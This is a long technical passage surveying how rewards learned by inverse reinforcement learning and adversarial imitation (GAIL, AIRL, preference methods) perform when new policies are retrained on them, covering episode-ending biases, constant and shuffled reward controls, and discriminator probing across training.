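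The Mirage reward has the same type of error, but in the real maze. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration seldom reaches that spot, yet new policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as badly as those trained on AIRL's state–action reward. A retraining score is therefore a poor measure of how much of a reward is wrong, because one overvalued spot can lower the score as much as errors throughout the reward. AIRL's errors were probably widespread, because a direct measure showed that its two rewards were much further from the true reward than those learned from labels or preferences.

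The right-hand column of the table gives the results for new policies trained on the same rewards in a maze with the wall moved. A policy from the original maze runs into the moved wall, so success requires learning a new route. Policies trained on the rewards from labels and preferences still succeeded. Those trained on AIRL's rewards failed, but AIRL's rewards had already failed in the original maze, so these scores cannot show whether dependence on the dynamics also contributed.

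In the moved-wall maze, the policy trained on the preference-based reward even scored higher on the true reward than the policy trained on the true reward itself (−5.04 against −6.59), and the 95% intervals do not overlap. PPO therefore had not found the best policy for the true reward within its million steps. The learned reward was presumably easier to optimize. A policy trained on the true reward is still a useful control, but its score is not an upper bound.

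The experiment provides limited evidence about AIRL in general. Each AIRL row describes one reward, so the narrow intervals cover only the variation between retrainings. Selecting the best of five runs favoured AIRL, but Gleave and colleagues tuned the other two methods while using mostly default settings for AIRL. They also trained those methods for 5 and 10 million steps, compared with one million for AIRL. They say they aimed to test measures of reward distance, not to rank learning algorithms.

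The listed entropy weights also differ, at 1.0 for AIRL and 0.01 for PPO in retraining. If the two numbers are comparable, the new policies lacked most of the entropy bonus needed to balance a reward resembling log π_E, which could explain some of the state–action failure. The mismatch explains the state-only failure less well, because a correct state-only reward does not need the bonus to balance it, and a smaller bonus should only make a policy pursue that reward more directly.

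### The same failure on simulated robots

Sapora and colleagues found similar failures with a GAIL-style algorithm on larger tasks. They trained demonstrators with PPO for 50 million steps on simulated walking and hopping robots and gave the learner 100 trajectories from each. The discriminator received states but not actions. The baseline already stabilised the discriminator's training with two common measures, a gradient penalty to keep its output from changing too abruptly and a declining learning rate.

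Sapora and colleagues then froze the final reward and trained new policies on it with five random seeds. On the Ant, the new policies ended with a negative true return. On the Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they improved at first, then stalled well below the demonstrator. Sapora and colleagues think these policies may be stuck in a local optimum that more training would not get them out of.

Theory predicts that training a new policy on a frozen GAIL-style reward will fail, because that reward should flatten out as imitation succeeds. AIRL's failure in PointMaze is more troubling, because its reward should remain useful even after the original policy matches the expert.

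Sapora and colleagues give a more general explanation that applies to any interleaved algorithm. A classical algorithm in effect retrains the policy at every iteration, so there is good reason to expect a new policy to learn from the reward it returns. That reason doesn't apply to interleaved algorithms, because they don't retrain the policy each time the reward changes.

Inefficient shaping may partly explain the stalls. But when Sapora and colleagues changed how the reward was trained, including keeping data from old policies and averaging several discriminators, new policies did much better with enough training. That comparison indicates that the baseline reward caused most of the stalling. Even the improved reward was slow to learn from on the Walker and the Ant, which suggests that shape and correctness were separate problems.

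### Relearning failures with preferences

McKinney and colleagues show that the trouble seen with adversarial training in the PointMaze results also occurs when the reward is learned from preferences. Their algorithm repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward, samples segments of its behaviour, obtains comparisons between them, and refits the reward. They call the co-trained policy the *sampler* and a policy trained later from scratch the *relearner*. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some randomness, so the experiments involve no human error.

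One experiment on the Half-Cheetah varied how many steps the sampler practised over the whole run while holding the number of comparisons at 2,000. Each setting used ten learned rewards and five relearners per reward, so the 50 relearners captured variation in both reward learning and retraining. More practice raised the sampler's true return but lowered the relearners', so in this experiment a better co-trained policy indicated a worse reward.

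The training data may explain this result. When the sampler trained for 8 million steps, the largest budget, it soon behaved well, and almost all the segments it supplied for comparison had high true reward. When it trained for 1 million steps, the segments ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the 8-million-step reward network closely fitted distinctions among good runs but learned too little about how to get from bad running to good, which a new policy must learn to do.

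This also helps explain why preferences worked in PointMaze. There, the algorithm drew its segments from a fixed sampling scheme instead of from a policy that kept improving, so the range of behaviour in its data did not narrow during training. The tasks differ too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A second experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. Because the grid is small, McKinney and colleagues could compute the relearner's policy directly from the frozen reward, without trial and error, so any failure is due to the reward rather than the optimiser.

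With a single reward network, results varied widely over 20 seeds. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. The samplers had spent most of their time in the inner half of the grid, so few comparisons covered the outer half, and the network's values there were largely arbitrary. In some runs the network gave its highest reward to the outer half, and the relearner went there. This is the same as the board's problem with D, except that nobody designed it.

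Averaging five separately trained networks removed the failures, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The networks tended to make errors in different places, so the average had lower false peaks. The co-trained samplers' scores hardly changed, so evaluating only those policies would have shown no benefit from averaging.

Training the sampler more does not always make the reward worse for relearning. In a 10-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, McKinney and colleagues saw no significant fall in the relearners' returns as the sampler's training budget grew, even though the reward drifted further from the true one. They suggest that in such a small grid the sampler either finds the best policy in every round or fails to explore at all, so a reward that works only for an experienced policy is unlikely to arise. They also caution that the Half-Cheetah's true reward is very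 simple, and that failures in more complex tasks may have other causes.

### Retraining tests from 2026

Some methods do recover rewards that can successfully train a new policy. McKinney and colleagues mention that new policies trained on rewards from f-IRL, published in 2020, matched the expert. A more recent example is LFIRL, introduced in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to learn a reward without training a policy alongside it. It first fits a model of the demonstrator's actions, then derives a Q-function from that model, and finally calculates a reward from the Q-function. Each stage runs once, so the reward doesn't have to be updated as a policy changes.

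Chen and colleagues tested LFIRL on three simulated robots and compared its episode returns with the experts'. LFIRL produces a reward but no policy, so these returns depend on a policy trained afterwards.

| Task | LFIRL, uniform reference | LFIRL, Gaussian reference | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 | 208 | 316 |
| Walker2d | 4,933 | 4,722 | 5,861 |
| Hopper | 3,414 | 3,868 | 4,098 |

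The reference is the policy that LFIRL assumes an agent would follow if it had no reward to pursue. With a uniform reference, which picks actions at random, returns are 83% to 90% of the expert's. The better choice of reference depends on the task, and demonstrations alone do not determine it. On the Swimmer, switching from the uniform reference to a Gaussian one lowers the return from 90% of the expert's to 66%.

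LFIRL's training data may explain part of its success. LFIRL fits its reward to the demonstrations and to transitions that the reference policy collected. When that policy acts at random, those transitions resemble a new learner's early mistakes. An interleaved method may stop training its reward on such mistakes long before it finishes.

The results in mazes are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues used soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, to train new policies on rewards learned from 2,000 demonstrations per maze. The policies reached the goal in 98% of attempts in a small U-shaped maze, 39% in a medium one and 31% in a large one. The correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.83 in the smallest maze and 0.84 in the largest, which suggests that the difficulty was search rather than a flawed reward. But a learned reward can correlate highly with the true one and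 still have a misleading peak. Training a policy on the true reward in each maze would help to decide between these explanations, but the reported comparisons do not include such a policy.

These scores also depend on settings that a user without the true reward would struggle to choose. LFIRL requires the Q-value of the demonstrator's actions to exceed that of nearby alternatives by a fixed margin. Halving that margin cut success in the small maze from 98% to 57%, and doubling it cut success to 61%.

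In a study of ship voyages, policies retrained on the frozen reward did better than one trained alongside the reward. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells and described each position by ice, weather, vessel type and where it lay relative to the destination. They compared AIRL with PEMIRL, a variant that also infers a hidden preference for each vessel.

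A ship crew's true reward is unknown, so the test was how often a new PPO agent reached the destination on held-out voyages. Averaged over three seeds, agents trained on the frozen AIRL reward arrived in 59.1% of episodes and those trained on PEMIRL's in 59.2%. A random agent arrived in 8.9%. PEMIRL's own co-trained policy arrived in only 4.2%, so its performance was a poor guide to the quality of the reward learned with it.

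GAIL's frozen signal did as well as the others, at 61.7%, which seems to contradict the theory that it should be useless. The co-trained policy's poor score may explain this. A GAIL discriminator becomes constant when the learner matches the expert, and a policy that rarely arrives is far from that match, so the discriminator can still separate purposeful sailing from aimless movement. The signal may therefore have been usable because imitation had failed. The same explanation would apply to the version of AIRL in the main comparison, which also used the discriminator's output directly as its reward.

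Arrival is also a lenient measure because it ignores the route. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues generated complete routes from the AIRL and PEMIRL rewards, the routes were 12 to 14 times too long. Even when an exact planning method replaced the learned policies, the AIRL routes were 947 km from the real ones by a standard measure of the largest gap between two paths. A simple linear reward produced much more realistic routes, with a gap of 45.6 km, but was the worst at training new agents to arrive. The choice between these rewards therefore depends on whether the user needs an agent that reaches port or a description of the routes ships take.

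*IR³* (2026) also reports a positive result for language models, in which a model trained on a reconstructed reward came close to the demonstrator's behaviour.

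## Checking whether episode endings do the work

A new policy can score well after training on a reward that contains no information about the task. This can happen whenever the policy's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. In many simulated tasks, the episode ends when a robot falls over or an agent reaches its goal, and the policy earns nothing afterwards. Even a constant reward then gives the policy a reason to avoid the ending if the reward is positive, or to reach it if the reward is negative.

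Suppose a policy can make an episode last either 50 steps or 1,000. Without discounting, the short episode earns 50 and the long one 1,000 at +1 per step, but at −1 per step they earn −50 and −1,000, so the short one is better. Discounting with γ = 0.99 narrows the gap but keeps the order, with totals of about 39.5 and 100 at +1 per step, or −39.5 and −100 at −1. A constant +1 is therefore enough for a robot to learn to balance if the episode lasts only while it stays upright, and a constant −1 is enough for an arm to learn to reach quickly if the episode ends when it touches its target.

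GAIL's usual rewards each have a fixed sign, and training the discriminator changes only their size. The discriminator's output D lies between 0 and 1, so −log(1−D) is always positive and encourages the policy to keep the episode going, while log D is always negative and encourages it to finish early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects *survival bias* and *termination bias*.

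### A discriminator that learned nothing

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, measured the return a policy can reach from the reward's sign alone on the Hopper, whose episodes end when the robot falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward, −log(1−D), was log 2, about 0.69, at every step. Without demonstrations or reward learning, the policy reached a return of about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's return and more than behavioural cloning achieved by copying the expert's actions.

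In theory, GAIL's reward becomes this same constant, log 2, once imitation succeeds. Retraining a policy on a perfectly converged GAIL discriminator would therefore repeat the experiment, and someone could easily mistake a third of expert performance for partial recovery of the reward.

The positive sign is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. In a three-state example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the demonstrator moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another policy steps back from the second state to the first once before finishing. An optimal discriminator trained on these two policies gives D = 1/2 for the step from the first state to the second and D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, so the rewards are 0.69 and 1.10. The backward step, which the demonstrator never takes, has a reward of 0. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78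 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour. The direct route would have the higher return only if γ were below about 0.73.

Kostrikov and colleagues saw this failure with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible or push one block next to another. They used 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality. With the reward −log(1−D), the policy failed completely, while their method, DAC, learned quickly. DAC as published both learns a reward for the ending and uses the log-ratio reward, log D − log(1−D), so this comparison may not isolate the effect of either.

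The log-ratio reward, which AIRL also uses, can be positive or negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that such rewards can overcome both biases. Kostrikov and colleagues, however, found that the policy still learns to end episodes early, because early in training the discriminator easily recognises the untrained policy and gives it mostly negative rewards.

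Implementations of the same algorithm can have opposite biases. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks in which an agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Over 15 seeds, two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when steps earned +1 and did worse than random when they earned −1. Another implementation did the reverse. A comparison on only one of the tasks would have ranked the implementations by their bias.

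### Giving the ending its own reward

Most code in effect assigns a reward of zero to everything after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues replace that zero with a learned value. They add an *absorbing state*, which the policy enters at the end of an episode and never leaves, to both the demonstrations and the policy's samples. An extra input to the discriminator is 1 in this state and 0 elsewhere. The discriminator can then learn a reward for having ended, r_end, and an episode that ends after T steps gains

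γᵀ r_end / (1 − γ)

This removes the advantage of a constant reward. If every step earns 1, including those in the absorbing state, the 50-step episode earns 39.5 before it ends and 60.5 afterwards, for a total of 100, about the same as the 1,000-step episode. Kostrikov and colleagues also ran AIRL's discriminator with and without a learned ending reward, and concluded that the discriminator needs this reward to stop policies from ending episodes early.

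The absorbing state should follow only real endings. *Handling Time Limits*, a tutorial for the simulated-task library Gymnasium, explains that a time limit interrupts an episode without reaching a terminal state. If the code treats both cases alike, a demonstrator that runs well for the full 1,000 steps appears to enter the same absorbing state as a robot that fell. Retraining also has to include the absorbing state and its learned reward, because otherwise the ending earns zero reward again and the bias returns.

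Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues tested the technique on a much larger scale in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), training more than 500,000 agents with randomly chosen settings. In five of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones were better. On these five tasks, −log(1−D) did much better than the other rewards when there was no absorbing state, but adding one removed its advantage. They infer that learning without an absorbing state was "driven to a large extent by the reward bias". They scored policies trained alongside the rewards, so the study shows how episode endings can inflate imitation scores but doesn't test frozen rewards.

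The technique is still in use, for example in *RAPID* (2025), which learns to fly drones from demonstrations. But the technique corrects only the bias. According to the documentation of *imitation*, an open-source library of these algorithms, episode endings still leak information about the task. If the demonstrator never falls, for instance, a discriminator can learn to penalise the absorbing state and ignore how the robot moves, and that penalty alone would teach a new policy to stay upright.

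### Rewards known only up to a constant

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode of T steps, or cT without discounting. That amount is the same for every policy only if all episodes have the same length. Otherwise, even a tiny constant can reverse the ranking of policies, as on the six-square board. Suppose the only reward is 10 for finishing a task. A policy that finishes in 50 steps collects 10, and one that wanders for 1,000 steps collects 0. Adding 0.011 to every step changes these totals to 10.55 and 11, so wandering now scores higher.

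This matters for theorems such as Cao and colleagues' result that behaviour at two discount factors determines the reward up to a constant. Adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policy as long as it is also added after the episode ends. If the code instead sets the reward to zero after the end, a reward that is correct in the theorem's sense can still train a policy to do the opposite of the task.

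Rewards learned from preferences have the same problem when people compare segments of equal length. In the two small tasks from Freire and colleagues, all such segments have the same true reward, so the comparisons contain no information. The reward network keeps its initial values, and some runs matched the expert while others did little better than random.

Routine processing can also introduce constants. Subtracting the average from a learned reward makes some values negative even if they were all positive before, and passing the reward through a sigmoid makes them all positive. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change any signs.

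The entropy bonus can also contain a constant. Some algorithms reward the policy's entropy, while others penalise its divergence from a uniform policy. With a finite set of actions, the two differ at each step by the weight on the bonus times the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 1.39 for a weight of one and four actions. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when episodes can end, this difference becomes a penalty for staying alive.

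AIRL's ideal reward, log π_E, also has a sign problem. With discrete actions it is never positive, because no probability exceeds 1. The entropy bonus cancels this on average when the new policy behaves like the demonstrator. Without the bonus, every uncertain choice adds a negative reward, which favours short episodes. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bias in language models, where adding up the log-probabilities of words favours short answers. To cancel the bias, the paper subtracts the log-probability that an earlier version of the model gives each word.

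With continuous actions, probability densities can exceed 1, which makes their logarithms positive, and the bias can go the other way. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, use a log-probability reward to fine-tune robot policies for handling objects. The reward is positive for demonstrated actions and zero in unfamiliar states, so if success ended the episode with no further reward, a robot could collect more reward by staying close to the demonstrations than by finishing the task.

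### Tasks of fixed length

A simpler solution is to make every episode equally long. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did this before the work on absorbing states, because termination conditions would have given the agent information that was supposed to come only from people's judgements. In the simulated robot tasks, the paper replaced early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or an episode ended.

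Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the end-of-episode signal in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* for a similar reason. They wanted to know what agents learn from curiosity alone, and noted that a reward of +1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for a high score in the Atari game Breakout.

Some software now requires fixed-length episodes by default. The imitation library raises an error when GAIL, AIRL or its preference-based method is trained on episodes of varying length, although users can turn this check off. A companion project, seals, provides fixed-length versions of common robot tasks. In goal-reaching tasks, the agent can stay at the goal until time runs out, as it does in *TW-CRL* (2025).

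Half-Cheetah episodes have always had a fixed length, so survival bias cannot explain McKinney and colleagues' retraining results on that robot. Standard Hopper episodes can end early, and a policy trained on a constant reward can score about 1,000 there. New policies trained on LFIRL's rewards scored more than three times that. Staying upright is unlikely to explain such high returns, though the two results come from different optimisers.

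### Constant and shuffled rewards as controls

Where episodes can end early, the retraining protocol needs two more controls, both with the same endings, optimiser and training budget as the main run. The first trains a new policy on a constant reward. The constants worth trying are +1, −1 and the learned reward's average, since the best sign depends on the task. The second trains a new policy on a shuffled version of the learned reward.

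To shuffle the reward, an experimenter can record the frozen reward network's outputs on many transitions, then give the new policy a randomly drawn output at each step. This preserves the reward's scale and its mix of positive and negative values but removes any connection to what the policy does. The sample should include transitions from an unskilled policy as well as the demonstrator's, because an adversarial reward may be mostly negative on one set and mostly positive on the other.

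Only the improvement over the best control counts as evidence about the learned reward. Suppose a policy trained on the true reward scores 3,000 on the Hopper, one trained on a constant reward scores 1,000, and one trained on the learned reward scores 1,500. The learned reward accounts for a quarter of the possible improvement (500 of 2,000), although its raw score is half that of the true reward. This test is strict because a correct reward for the Hopper includes a bonus for staying upright, and this measure excludes that part.

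*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) uses the constant control. Its method, D-REX, adds increasing amounts of noise to an imitation policy and learns a reward that ranks the less noisy behaviour higher. For Atari games, the reward passes through a sigmoid and is therefore always positive, so the experimenters also trained agents on a reward of +1 per step.

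| Game | Best demonstration | Constant +1 | D-REX reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,583.5 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 68.9 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 17,073.8 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,122.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in six games, but in three of them (Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert) the constant reward did too. The strongest evidence for the learned reward comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the episode indefinitely by doing nothing, so it learned almost nothing useful from the constant reward. Each D-REX score is the best of three training runs, which makes the smaller gaps less certain.

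The robot experiments by Scherer and colleagues include a similar comparison. On most tasks, their baselines received a constant reward of −1 per step until success ended the episode, which fully specifies the task. One baseline had the same policy architecture, pretraining and initial data as their method. The learned reward did better overall, with success rates of at least 90% on five of six tasks, so it provided useful guidance beyond the incentive to finish. However, these policies started from demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that the learned reward could train a policy from scratch.

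Setting the reward to zero can also show how an episode's ending affects what a policy learns. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervises a policy and can stop the episode. Even when the added fine-tuning reward was always zero, the policy learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. Treating the stop as an interruption, like a time limit, instead of a real ending fixed the problem.

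Tests with shuffled rewards are harder to find in published work. In a close parallel from research on human choice, *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) replaces each participant's reward sequence with another participant's. This keeps the rewards realistic but breaks their link to the participant's choices. The study cautions that shuffling rewards and deleting them are different tests. Permanently reassigning rewards among states likewise differs from drawing a fresh random reward at every step, because reassignment creates new high-reward states for a policy to seek out.

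Constant rewards can also succeed for reasons unrelated to endings in offline reinforcement learning, because a policy trains on a fixed set of recorded behaviour and typically stays close to it. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in standard datasets with zero or with the dataset's average. On a medium-quality Hopper dataset, the average reward scored 1,192.8, compared with 1,152.1 for the true reward. In a medium-sized maze, the average reward did much worse, scoring 30.5 compared with 134.6 for the true reward.

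Shin and colleagues used these controls to choose tasks for testing learned rewards. They compared the score from training on the true reward with the scores from uninformative rewards and a random policy, dividing its lead over the best of these by its lead over the worst. They looked for tasks where this ratio exceeded 20%. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that offline training often produces good policies even when the true reward is negated. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore checks each dataset with zero, random and negated rewards.

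Experiments on language models also need such a control, because training on random rewards can improve some models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of one model on the same responses with the same random rewards and got different results, so each starting model needs its own control run.

In Vaidheeswaran and colleagues' study of Arctic shipping, if episodes end on arrival, an agent trained on −1 per step would be a more demanding comparison than the random agent. This comparison would be especially informative because the three frozen rewards led to such similar arrival rates, which might partly reflect a shared incentive to finish.

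## Probing the discriminator across stages of training

Retraining with controls shows whether an agent can learn a task from a frozen reward, but if it can't, retraining doesn't show where the reward is wrong. To look for the fault more directly, an experimenter can save copies of the discriminator during training and use each one to score the same recordings of good and bad behaviour.

### Building and reading the grid

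The experimenter saves the discriminator every few iterations of an ordinary adversarial run. The experimenter also needs recordings of behavior that range from clumsy to skilled, such as those from successive versions of a policy learning from the true reward. Every saved discriminator then scores every recording, which gives a grid with one row per discriminator and one column per recording.

If the reward didn't depend on the learner, scores would rise with the quality of the behaviour in every row. A small calculation shows what happens when it does. Suppose a robot can be fallen, stumbling or running, and the demonstrator spends 10%, 20% and 70% of its time in these states. The learner starts at 70%, 20% and 10%, later reaches 40%, 20% and 40%, and ends at 8%, 20% and 72%. With an optimal discriminator and the log-ratio reward, the average rewards per step are:

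| Discriminator trained against | Early recording | Middle recording | Late recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early learner | −1.17 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| Middle learner | −0.91 | −0.33 | 0.29 |
| Late learner | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.002 |

The early and middle discriminators rank the recordings correctly, but the late one ranks them in reverse. The late learner falls slightly less often than the demonstrator, so a fall has become weak evidence that the robot is the demonstrator. The same overshoot reversed the rewards in the two-state world. The late discriminator gives a fallen robot a 56% chance of being the demonstrator, so it would also misclassify a recording consisting entirely of falls.

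Rescaling each row to run from 0 to 1 makes the rankings easier to compare but hides that the scores span only about 0.16 in the last row, compared with 2.4 in the first. After rescaling, a nearly constant reward can look identical to a strongly wrong one, so the raw scores are worth checking too.

### Late discriminators on the Half-Cheetah

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, built this grid for the Half-Cheetah. They trained GAIL on eight demonstration trajectories (8,000 state–action pairs) from a PPO policy with a return of about 3,930, and saved its discriminator every five iterations. Separately, they trained a policy from scratch on the true reward and stored the data it produced at each iteration.

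For each discriminator and each batch of stored data, they calculated the share of state–action pairs with D below 0.5, which are the pairs the discriminator correctly classified as not the demonstrator's. They also calculated the average GAIL reward, −log(1−D), rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each discriminator.

Early discriminators were better at classifying low-return data as not coming from the demonstrator. Discriminators from the end of training could not do this, although they classified high-return data more accurately. They also gave poor behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour. The raw rewards showed the same pattern, so rescaling did not cause it.

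A policy that performs as well as the demonstrator should get a high reward, even if a classifier can tell the two apart. A discriminator that correctly tells them apart gives the policy a low reward, so high accuracy on good behaviour does not make it a good reward function. The reward grid is therefore a better guide than the accuracy grid to the quality of the learned reward.

In Luo and colleagues' runs on this task, GAIL's co-trained policies reached an average return of about 4,252, above the demonstrator's, so their performance gave no sign of the reversed rewards. Episode endings cannot explain the reversal because the task has a fixed length. A new policy trained on the final discriminator would start with the clumsy behaviour that this discriminator overvalues, and its reward would fall as it improved.

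### Forgetting and its alternatives

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it trains on a new one. In GAIL, the discriminator's task changes at every iteration because it has to distinguish the demonstrator from the latest policy. As training continues, updates for the latest policy overwrite what the network learned about earlier ones, which would produce policy dependence.

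A simpler explanation is that the final discriminator never trained on the states in question. The recorded policy learned from the true reward and may have stumbled in ways that GAIL's policy never did. In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a discriminator learns only to separate the demonstrator from the current policy, so its output elsewhere is often arbitrary.

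The early rows of the Half-Cheetah grid suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Early discriminators recognised poor recordings that later ones missed, so the network had the ability and lost it. Forgetting could explain the loss, but it isn't the only possible cause. In the three-state example, every discriminator is optimal for its own learner, yet the last one misclassifies falls and ranks the recordings in reverse. GAIL's policies outscored the demonstrator on the Half-Cheetah, so overshoot could have contributed there too.

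If forgetting is the cause, training on old data should help. Luo and colleagues tested a version of GAIL whose discriminator trains on samples from a store of up to 5 million state–action pairs, compared with 100,000 in the standard version. Each iteration added 10,000 pairs, so the larger store could hold data from 500 iterations and the smaller one from ten.

They then trained new policies on the final rewards and counted how often the learned and true returns moved in the same direction from one policy update to the next. If the learned reward were unrelated to the true one, the two returns would move in the same direction about half the time.

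| Task | Agreement, recent data only | Agreement, old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Walker | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Keeping old data helped on three tasks but made the reward worse on the Half-Cheetah, the task where forgetting had been diagnosed. This is a weak test of the diagnosis, because dynamics dependence and the new policies, which were trained under altered gravity, could also have affected the scores. Even so, forgetting is hard to accept as a complete explanation for the Half-Cheetah when the obvious remedy made the reward worse.

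The gains on the other tasks aren't specific evidence of forgetting either, because old data also corrects overshoot. If the discriminator in the three-state example compared the demonstrator with the average of all three learners, falling would receive a reward of −1.37 and running 0.54, which puts them in the right order. The unchanged Half-Cheetah gives firmer evidence that the last discriminator lacks something. There, the average of discriminators saved throughout training could teach a new policy, while GAIL's final discriminator could not bring one up to the demonstrator's level.

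A cleaner test of forgetting would use the final discriminator to score two sets of equally poor recordings, one from GAIL's own early policies and one from a separately trained policy. Early versions of the discriminator trained on the first set, so errors there would point to forgetting or overshoot. If the final discriminator failed only on the second set, lack of training on those recordings would be the better explanation. This test also suits someone who has only demonstrations, because the GAIL run already produces the early policies' recordings, and their order in training gives a rough ranking of quality.

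### Pausing the policy in motion imitation

Policy dependence is a practical nuisance in character animation, where the popular method adversarial motion priors (AMP) uses a discriminator to score how natural movement looks. The discriminator compares pairs of consecutive states with motion-capture data, and its output can be added to a reward for a task such as reaching a target. Although one measure of natural movement could in principle serve many tasks, *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that adversarial priors almost always need retraining for each new controller, so users have to keep the original motion data.

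Diwan and colleagues examined AMP's discriminator on a simulated humanoid learning to walk. In one experiment, they trained the policy on 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then paused it and continued to train the discriminator. They plotted the rewards from several independent rollouts of the paused policy.

The rewards varied widely even though the policy had stopped changing, and their range differed greatly between the three stopping points. They varied less the longer the policy had trained. Diwan and colleagues suggest that as the policy's movements become more like the demonstrations, fewer of them fall in regions where the discriminator's output is arbitrary. Their full walking runs used 60 million samples, and even the last stopping point came only a sixth of the way through. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the discriminator a user would freeze at the end of training.

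It is also unclear how much of the variation came from the discriminator, because a paused policy can still move differently from one rollout to the next, particularly if its starting pose varies. Scoring one fixed set of rollouts with successive discriminators, as in a single column of the grid, would remove this source of variation. Even then, the spread would need to be compared with the difference in reward between good and bad walking, because the discriminator's raw output has no fixed scale.

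Another experiment stopped training the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, then retrained the discriminator to distinguish the policy's movements from the demonstrations. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations. Its output for the policy's movements fell rapidly towards zero, and so did its gradient, which measures how much a small change in movement would alter the output.

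GAIL's theory predicts a flat reward once the policy matches the demonstrator. Here the reward instead flattened because the discriminator could distinguish the two so easily that it classified everything the policy did as non-expert. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* that adversarial training can become uninformative when policy and expert are far apart, and *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes discriminators becoming overconfident early in training.

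In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, the thesis behind the AMP experiments, Diwan (2024) argues that a nearly constant reward gives the policy no direction for improvement because the expected policy gradient is zero. This holds only if the policy can't affect how long an episode lasts, but here it can, because an episode ends when the simulated humanoid falls.

Diwan and colleagues also tested the discriminator on demonstrations with increasing amounts of added noise. On average, its output fell as the movements became less like the originals, as a useful reward should. However, the standard deviation at each distance from the originals was large compared with the average, so the ranking of any two movements was unreliable.

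In a simpler task, an agent had to follow an L-shaped path to a goal. Diwan and colleagues mapped the reward for every possible next step from one fixed position. The map changed during training, even though the position and the demonstrations stayed the same.

AMP still imitated well. Diwan and colleagues compared it with their own method, which learns its reward from the demonstrations before any policy training. Both methods had an average pose error of 0.51 metres on walking, and AMP had the lower error on four of the other five motions. Diwan and colleagues call it an open question why adversarial methods work so well, and suggest that the constantly changing policy may keep the discriminator from perfectly separating the policy's motions from the demonstrations. If so, the discriminator's usefulness depends on continued training against a changing policy, and freezing the discriminator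 ends that training.

### Discriminators that use irrelevant features

A discriminator can also separate the policy from the demonstrator by something unrelated to the task, such as the lighting or the colour of the robot. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why this gets worse as imitation improves. Early in training, clumsy movement is enough to identify the policy. Once the policy moves like the demonstrator, irrelevant differences may be the only ones left. A discriminator from late in training can therefore be a poor reward even if it retains everything it learned earlier.

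The experiments used simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block, and it scored 1 for each step in which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode. A harder version added a blue block and a green block that were irrelevant to the task.

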